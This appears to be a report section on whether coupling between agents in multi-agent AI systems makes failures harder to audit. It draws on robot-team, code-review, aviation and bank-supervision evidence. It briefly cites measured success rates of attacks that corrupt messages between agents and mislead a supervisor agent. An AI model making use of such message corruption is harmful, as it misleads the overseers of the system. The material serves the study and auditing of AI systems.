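Task difficulty is a problem because developers probably build more elaborate systems for harder tasks. The best remedy is to give every system the same tasks. *MESA* (2026) shows how much the task can matter. It measured how often attacks on messages between agents succeeded, and the rate ranged from about 10% in a mesh to 35% in a chain for customer service, but reached only 7% in debates. Each customer service agent held different facts, so one corrupted message could mislead the supervisor, while the debaters could all see the question.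 Two systems with the same message routes can therefore depend on those routes to very different degrees. If the systems can't all be given the same tasks, researchers can at least balance the tasks across systems. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) compared how well information survives in different topologies, and the differences remained after two checks for imbalance in the tasks' subject and difficulty.

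The skill of the auditing model could hide a real effect. Coupling would seem not to matter if the auditor were so weak that it failed on every system, or so strong that it always succeeded. The study should have several auditors of different ability examine all the systems. It should also disguise the systems, because an auditor may recognise a popular framework from its training. Liu and colleagues did this in MAScope by replacing agents' names with placeholders. The model that produced the text being audited also matters. A text-based failure detector tested by Naagarajan and Streif scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open model did. If the tightly coupled systems used a different base model from the others, researchers could mistake the effect of the model for an effect of coupling.

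Framework is the last major alternative explanation for differences in audit difficulty. It affects prompts, logs and the division of work, and often also determines the topology. The sample should include tightly and loosely coupled systems from each framework, so that the researchers can compare systems within a framework before combining the results.

### Changing the coupling of one system

Comparing existing systems can show that a coupling score predicts audit difficulty, which is what auditors need to know when deciding where to spend their time. It can't rule out every other explanation for the difficulty, because systems also differ in ways that nobody thinks to measure. To test whether reducing coupling would make a system easier to audit, researchers should change the coupling of one system and keep its tasks, models, prompts and logging the same.

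Researchers could, for example, run the five-agent system with and without the link that lets the planner read the tester's results, plant the same faults in both versions, and assign auditors at random. Detecting a drop in step-level accuracy from 50% to 40% would take nearly 390 audits of each version. The result would apply only to this link in this system, and the comparison wouldn't fully isolate the effect of coupling, because the link also makes the planner's input longer.

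A better design would repeat the comparison across systems. Suppose the measured drop averaged 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between systems. About 20 systems, each in two versions, would be enough to detect it. This is far fewer than 85 because each system serves as its own control. It would take less work to run this experiment first and do the larger survey only if the experiment found an effect.

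The controlled traces that Liu and colleagues built for MAScope could provide some of the material for this test. They vary the topology within one codebase, and each topology has a similar mix of eight language models and the same kinds of planted fault. MAScope recognised the topology in 89% of the traces from systems with a central agent but only 57% of those from systems with a shared message pool. In natural traces, which contained clues from the framework, it did best on the message pool, at 99%. This suggests that shared memory can make links harder to see without those clues. An inexpensive next step would be to give the same traces to auditors and ask them to find the planted faults.

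### Evidence from robot teams and code review

The closest existing tests of live oversight come from people controlling several robots. Researchers in this field have measured coordination demand, which compares two periods. One is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far. The other is how much of that time the operator spends controlling other robots to keep them in step with it:

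coordination demand = time spent on the other robots / time the robot can work unattended

If a robot can work unattended for 20 seconds and the operator spends 5 of them on its partner, the coordination demand is 0.25. It is 0 when the robots are independent and 1 when the operator has no free time.

In the first of two experiments, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway. Each person worked under three conditions, in varying order. When they steered the robots directly, coordination demand was 1, and none of them managed any of the simple matching task they had on the side. When they could set destinations, they had some free time. Replacing one robot with a weaker model made the pushes uneven and significantly increased the total demand on people's attention (p = 0.045).

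In the second experiment, 19 people used six robots to search damaged buildings for victims. Three robots mapped the building and three carried cameras. People could mark a victim only inside the mapped area. When the mapping robots followed the camera robots automatically, coordination demand for the camera robots fell sharply (p < 0.001), and people spent less time controlling robots. They also found slightly more victims, though this could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

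Other results from the second experiment are less encouraging for a coupling score. Giving the mapping robots a longer scanning range raised their coordination demand, yet people found more victims. The researchers had expected coordination demand to correlate with the number of victims found, but it didn't. The unit of measurement also mattered, because people spent more time on control with the longer range but gave the mapping robots more separate commands with the shorter one.

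These experiments are good evidence that dependence between components can take up a supervisor's attention. But the researchers calculated coordination demand from the operators' behaviour, so it is closer to a measure of workload than a prediction of it. The operators also had to coordinate the robots themselves, while an auditor only has to understand what the components did. *Modeling and analysis of task complexity in single-operator multi-robot teams* (2014) comes closer to a prediction, with a model of task complexity that covers dependencies between tasks. In a preliminary experiment, key parts of the model had a significant effect on operators' mental workload.

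Code review is more like an audit. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues had 28 developers review changes to a program, either all together or split into coherent parts. They measured defects found, false alarms, suggested improvements, time and understanding. Splitting the changes led to fewer false alarms, which would save an auditor some effort but doesn't mean the auditor would find more faults. Splitting a change also doesn't alter how the parts of the code depend on one another, only how the reviewer sees them.

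The table compares these studies with the main findings on software, agents and neural networks.

| Study | Coupling | Outcome | Independent systems | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturtevant | Structural | Bug fixes per file | 1 product | File size, age, branching, other changes |
| Xu and colleagues | Structural | Repairs and other changes | 18 repositories, plus 6 held out | Lines of code |
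| Sammarco | Structural | Users' ratings | 1, in two versions | Same simulated system |
| Gao and colleagues | Structural, inside a network | Circuit size | 1 family of small models | Predictive ability |
| *AgentCollabBench* | Structural | Information lost between agents | 5 topologies | Task subject and difficulty |
| Liu and colleagues (MAScope) | Structural | Type of failure | 3 frameworks | None separating framework from topology |
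| Riedl | Statistical | Success in a game | 1 game | Shuffled data, simulated agents |
| Liu (*The Contagion Tensor*) | Statistical | None besides the coupling | 1 set-up | Isolated agents |
| Liu and colleagues (ValueFlow) | Causal | Change in final outputs | Several test networks | Unperturbed runs |
| Yu and colleagues | Causal | Effect on output, finding a disabled agent | 6 workflows | Same questions without the error |
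| Chen and colleagues | Not scored | Attribution accuracy | 3 | Same auditor and type of record |
| Robot experiments | Dependence within the task | Operators' attention | 2 simulated tasks | Same people in every condition |
| di Biase and colleagues | Changes reviewed together or split | Defects found, false alarms, time | 1 review experiment | Same review process |

Only two groups, Chen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, measured how well anyone could trace a failure in a system of agents, and neither tested whether a coupling score predicted how well they could. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (Souza and Machado, 2026) describes a planned study that will compare evaluations using separate metrics for each component with evaluations using only general ones, such as the overall success rate, to see which makes it clearer what failed. The study will not vary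 the coupling of the system, but Souza and Machado intend to log the plans, tool calls and memory retrievals of several open-source agents, and a coupling study could use the same records.

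## Using a coupling score to plan an audit or change a system

Nobody has yet shown that a coupling score predicts audit difficulty, so auditors have no sound basis for passing or failing a system on one. They can still use the score, and the map behind it, to decide where to spend their time. If the score is misleading, they may start with the wrong component, which is less serious than approving an unsafe system. They should also spend part of their time, perhaps a fifth, on components that the score ranks low, because otherwise they might never learn that the ranking was wrong.

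### Logs and joint reviews

Fuller traces made failures much easier to locate in TraceElephant, but operators may be unwilling to record everything. A map shows where extra logging would record the most. In variant three of the example system, the shared memory is part of 10 of the 16 links, so a log of every read and write to it would cover most of the ways the agents can affect one another. In the original system, the best place to add logging is the coder C, which is part of four of the six links.

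The map also suggests which components one person should review together. In variant two, the planner, researcher, coder and tester form a loop, and a reviewer who sees only one of them can't tell whether it made a mistake or received one from another component. But the map doesn't show how faults in the researcher R and the tester T interact, which only joint tests can reveal. If different people reviewed the two agents, each might find a fault that did little harm on its own and give it a low priority.

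### Six runs instead of 1,024

Suppose a system has ten components, and the developer has written a new version of each. Testing every combination of old and new versions takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs. If the auditor is worried only about pairs of versions that don't work together, six runs are enough.

| Run | Components with the new version |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
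| D | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| E | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| F | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Each component uses its new version in a different set of three of the five runs from B to F. Any two such sets overlap, so every pair of new versions runs together at least once. Because the sets differ, each component in a pair is also new at least once while the other is old. Run A covers the pairs of old versions. Twelve runs are enough to cover triples, because the 12-run Plackett–Burman design, a standard plan for industrial experiments, includes all eight combinations of old and new versions for any three components.

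The six runs can also narrow down the cause of a failure. If only run B fails, and the failure requires two new versions, the pair must be 1 and 6, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4, because every other pair in run B also appears in a run that passed. Three more runs would identify which pair is responsible.

That reasoning assumes that a bad combination always fails, which is rarely true of language models. If it fails 60% of the time, a single run misses it 40% of the time. Repeating each of the six runs five times, for a total of 30 runs, reduces the chance of missing it to about 1%. But if a sound system fails 5% of the time, five repeats of a harmless combination will include at least one failure 23% of the time, so the auditor has to compare failure rates, not just look for any failure.

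A coupling score helps the auditor choose which components to test more thoroughly. If four of the ten components appear tightly coupled, 16 runs can include every combination of those four and still cover every pair among all ten. If the score is wrong about the four, the auditor has done only ten unnecessary runs.

### How many factors cause a failure

Whether pairs and triples are enough depends on how many conditions usually have to combine to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to high and the time to 20 minutes, the count is two. The US standards institute NIST reports that one or two conditions caused most software failures in the applications it examined, and that three or more caused progressively fewer. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly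 all of the failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six conditions.

If no failure needs more than six factors, testing every combination of six is in a sense as good as testing everything. For ten components with two versions each, this would take at least 64 runs. An earlier, more cautious NIST summary found a maximum of four to six factors across six studies, one of which used planted errors, and called the evidence inconclusive. Failure reports may also understate the number of factors, because people are less likely to find and explain a failure that needs many conditions at once.

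The rule may not apply to agents. NIST's factors are mostly input values and settings, and an agent that reads free text has too many of these to list. An auditor who tests pairs of agent versions and finds no problems should treat that result as evidence only about the versions and inputs tested.

### Coupling analysis in aviation

Aviation regulators already require coupling analysis. DO-178C, the main guidance for certifying aircraft software, covers data coupling and control coupling. *A Non-Intrusive Approach for Measuring Data and Control Coupling b/w Software Components* (2024) describes data coupling as a component's dependence on data that it doesn't exclusively control, and control coupling as the manner or degree in which one component influences another's execution. In variant two, the coder's use of the plan is data coupling. A failed test that makes the planner start again would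 be control coupling.

The guidance sets no limit on either kind of coupling. According to LDRA's *Understanding and Measuring Data Coupling & Control Coupling*, developers must show that the tests derived from the software's requirements exercised the coupling between components. Rapita Systems' *Discover Data Coupling & Control Coupling* adds that this requirement applies to the three most critical of the five software levels, and that the top two require independent verification. Both companies sell tools for this analysis.

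*Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Handbook* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), written at Boeing for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how to do the coupling analysis. It addresses the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, which required the analysis but gave no measurable criterion for passing. The handbook proposes measuring the share of dependencies that the tests cover. The developer first lists the dependencies between components, which may concern the order in which components run, their timing, which component controls another, or the data that passes between them. The verifier then matches each dependency to a test, review or other check, and has to justify any that no test covers.

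For the example system, this would mean a test, or a written reason for not having one, for each of six links. Variant three would need the same for 16 links. A more coupled system therefore requires more work, but making it look less coupled would gain the developer only a shorter list, which a reviewer can check against the code. This seems a better model for AI audits than a maximum score.

It has limits, though. Rapita Systems notes that applicants choose their own definition of a component, so the problem of choosing units remains. A test can also exercise a link without showing that it works for every message, and a list of links would omit the interaction between R and T. Chilenski and Kurtz considered their method only an interim solution for programs that choose which code to call while running. They also assumed that any substitute component interacts with the rest of the program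 as the original did. Both problems would be worse in an AI system, because agents choose their tools while running and a new version of a language model rarely behaves exactly like the old one.

### Scoring how interconnected banks are

Bank supervisors use a score to identify banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and these banks have to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, began identifying them after the 2008 financial crisis. Its *Global systemically important banks* gives equal weight to five categories: size, international activity, complexity, how hard the bank would be to replace, and interconnectedness.

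The interconnectedness score averages the bank's share of three totals for all the sampled banks: their claims on financial institutions, their debts to financial institutions, and the securities they have issued. A bank with shares of 4%, 3% and 2% scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a percent), which adds 60 points to its overall score. An overall score of 130 puts a bank on the list, and its capital requirement generally rises with every further 100 points.

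These are measures of volume, so a large bank scores high even if its links are ordinary for its size. The score also doesn't show which other banks would suffer if that bank failed. The Committee measures the impact of a failure, not its likelihood. Supervisors can override the score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence.

### How banks lower their scores

Most of the indicators depend on a bank's position at the end of its financial year. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tested whether banks shrink temporarily before that date, using data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. It compared 15 banks that were usually just below a threshold, and so had the most to gain, with the other 55.

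Naylor and colleagues looked mainly at the face value of derivatives that banks trade outside exchanges. Before the capital requirements took effect in 2016, banks just below a threshold and other banks both reduced this value by about 5% at year-end compared with the quarters before and after. Afterwards, the banks just below a threshold made larger reductions, exceeding 20% in 2019, while the others behaved as before. After controlling for other differences, the researchers estimate that the rules led banks just below a threshold to cut an extra 8 percentage points, or about €30 trillion a year, which is around half of the total year-end contraction.

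This is strong evidence of gaming, because the two groups behaved alike until the incentive appeared. But it applies only indirectly to interconnectedness, since these derivatives count towards complexity. Repos, a form of short-term secured lending, do count towards interconnectedness, but the estimated effect on them, 13 points, was only marginally significant. The year-by-year estimates for derivatives were significant only from 2017 to 2019.

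Pliszka and Schlam found in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* that banks on the G-SIB list cut their exposures at year-end about twice as much as other large banks, then increased them more in the new year. The industry associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA dispute that the evidence is robust. Their doubts are reasonable for repos but harder to defend for derivatives, and their members would bear the cost of stricter reporting. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year, preferably of daily values. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing in October.

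A developer could manipulate a coupling score more easily than a bank can shed derivatives, for example by splitting one agent into several or disconnecting a shared memory for the week of the assessment. Auditors can make this harder by choosing the units themselves and using traces from randomly chosen days. They should also avoid sharp thresholds, because the banks with the most to gain from crossing a threshold changed their behaviour most.

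### When less coupling makes a system worse

Even a genuine reduction in coupling can do harm. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and the system combined their answers without comparing them. In the others, agents debated with one another, reported to a central orchestrator that checked their work, or did both. The study tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a form of organisation and one of six benchmarks, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same.

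The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

| Organisation | Messages per turn | Success rate | Error amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0 | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 0.41 | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Central orchestrator | 0.39 | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Both | 0.24 | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

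The independent team had the fewest links between agents and did worst. Kim and colleagues report that it amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for the team with a central checker. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, so they don't mean that the independent team made 17 times as many mistakes. Oddly, the estimate was highest for agents that never coordinated. Failure rates differed much less between the teams.

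The comparison also doesn't show that independence itself is harmful. The independent team had no way to reject a bad answer, and a simple vote might have helped without any messages between agents. Results varied by task. A central orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63% on financial analysis, but halved it on a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on that task, and the independent team did worst. On command-line tasks, the independent team slightly outperformed a single agent, while the centralised team did 19% worse.

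Kim and colleagues then used regression to predict success from the model's ability, the task and several measures of coordination. The coefficients for coordination overhead (0.011, p = 0.61) and error amplification (0.014, p = 0.66) were indistinguishable from zero. Model ability, number of tools and number of agents alone explained 36.0% of the variance in held-out configurations. Adding the coordination measures raised this only to 36.3%, and including the single agent's success rate and interaction terms brought it to 37.3%.

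This result weakens the case for predicting a system's behaviour from a few coordination measures, but it doesn't show that coordination is unimportant. The researchers gave each form of organisation one value per measure and used it for all six benchmarks. With only five forms, the regression was unlikely to separate the effects of the measures. One interaction term suggested that error amplification does more harm where a single agent already performs well, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing 19 terms.

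The study measured performance, not auditability. A central orchestrator might make an audit easier by putting most of the evidence in one place, or harder because its early mistakes become visible only later, as seemed to happen in Magentic-One.

Performance still affects the audit, because the auditor has more failures to trace when a system fails more often. Suppose a developer removes the feedback link from variant two to reduce its coupling. Tracing a failure now takes 24 minutes instead of 30, but the system can no longer revise its plans, so it fails in 30 runs out of 100 instead of 20. The total tracing time for 100 runs rises from 600 minutes to 720. The developer should therefore measure both the failure rate and the tracing time per failure before making such a change permanent.

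### What to report with the score

A coupling score is of little use to other people unless they know what choices went into it. The table shows what a report on the original example system might contain, assuming the researcher and tester come from the same outside supplier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Units | Five agents, with each tool counted as part of the agent that calls it; splitting the coder into three would lower the score to 53% |
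| Source of the map | Code of the version now in use, compared with 200 traces from randomly chosen days |
| Measure | Propagation cost, counting each agent paired with itself: 60% |
| Uncertainty | 72% if the researcher reads data that the tester stores with the supplier |
| Access | Code and full traces for the planner, coder and report writer; only inputs and outputs for the other two |
| Left out | The base model that all five agents share, side effects of tools, and interactions between faults |

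The 72% comes from one unknown link. If the researcher depends on the tester, the researcher, coder and tester form a loop, and the number of dependent pairs rises from 15 to 18 out of 25. A direct link in the other direction would leave the number at 15, because the tester already depends on the researcher through the coder. An auditor who works through the unknown links this way can see which one to ask the supplier about first.

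For a score based on runs, the report should also include the number of runs and a confidence interval. If the auditor changed components to measure their influence, the report should list the replacements and whether the other components were sound at the time, since faults in them can change the result. It should include the date and the model versions, because a supplier can replace a model without changing anything on the map.
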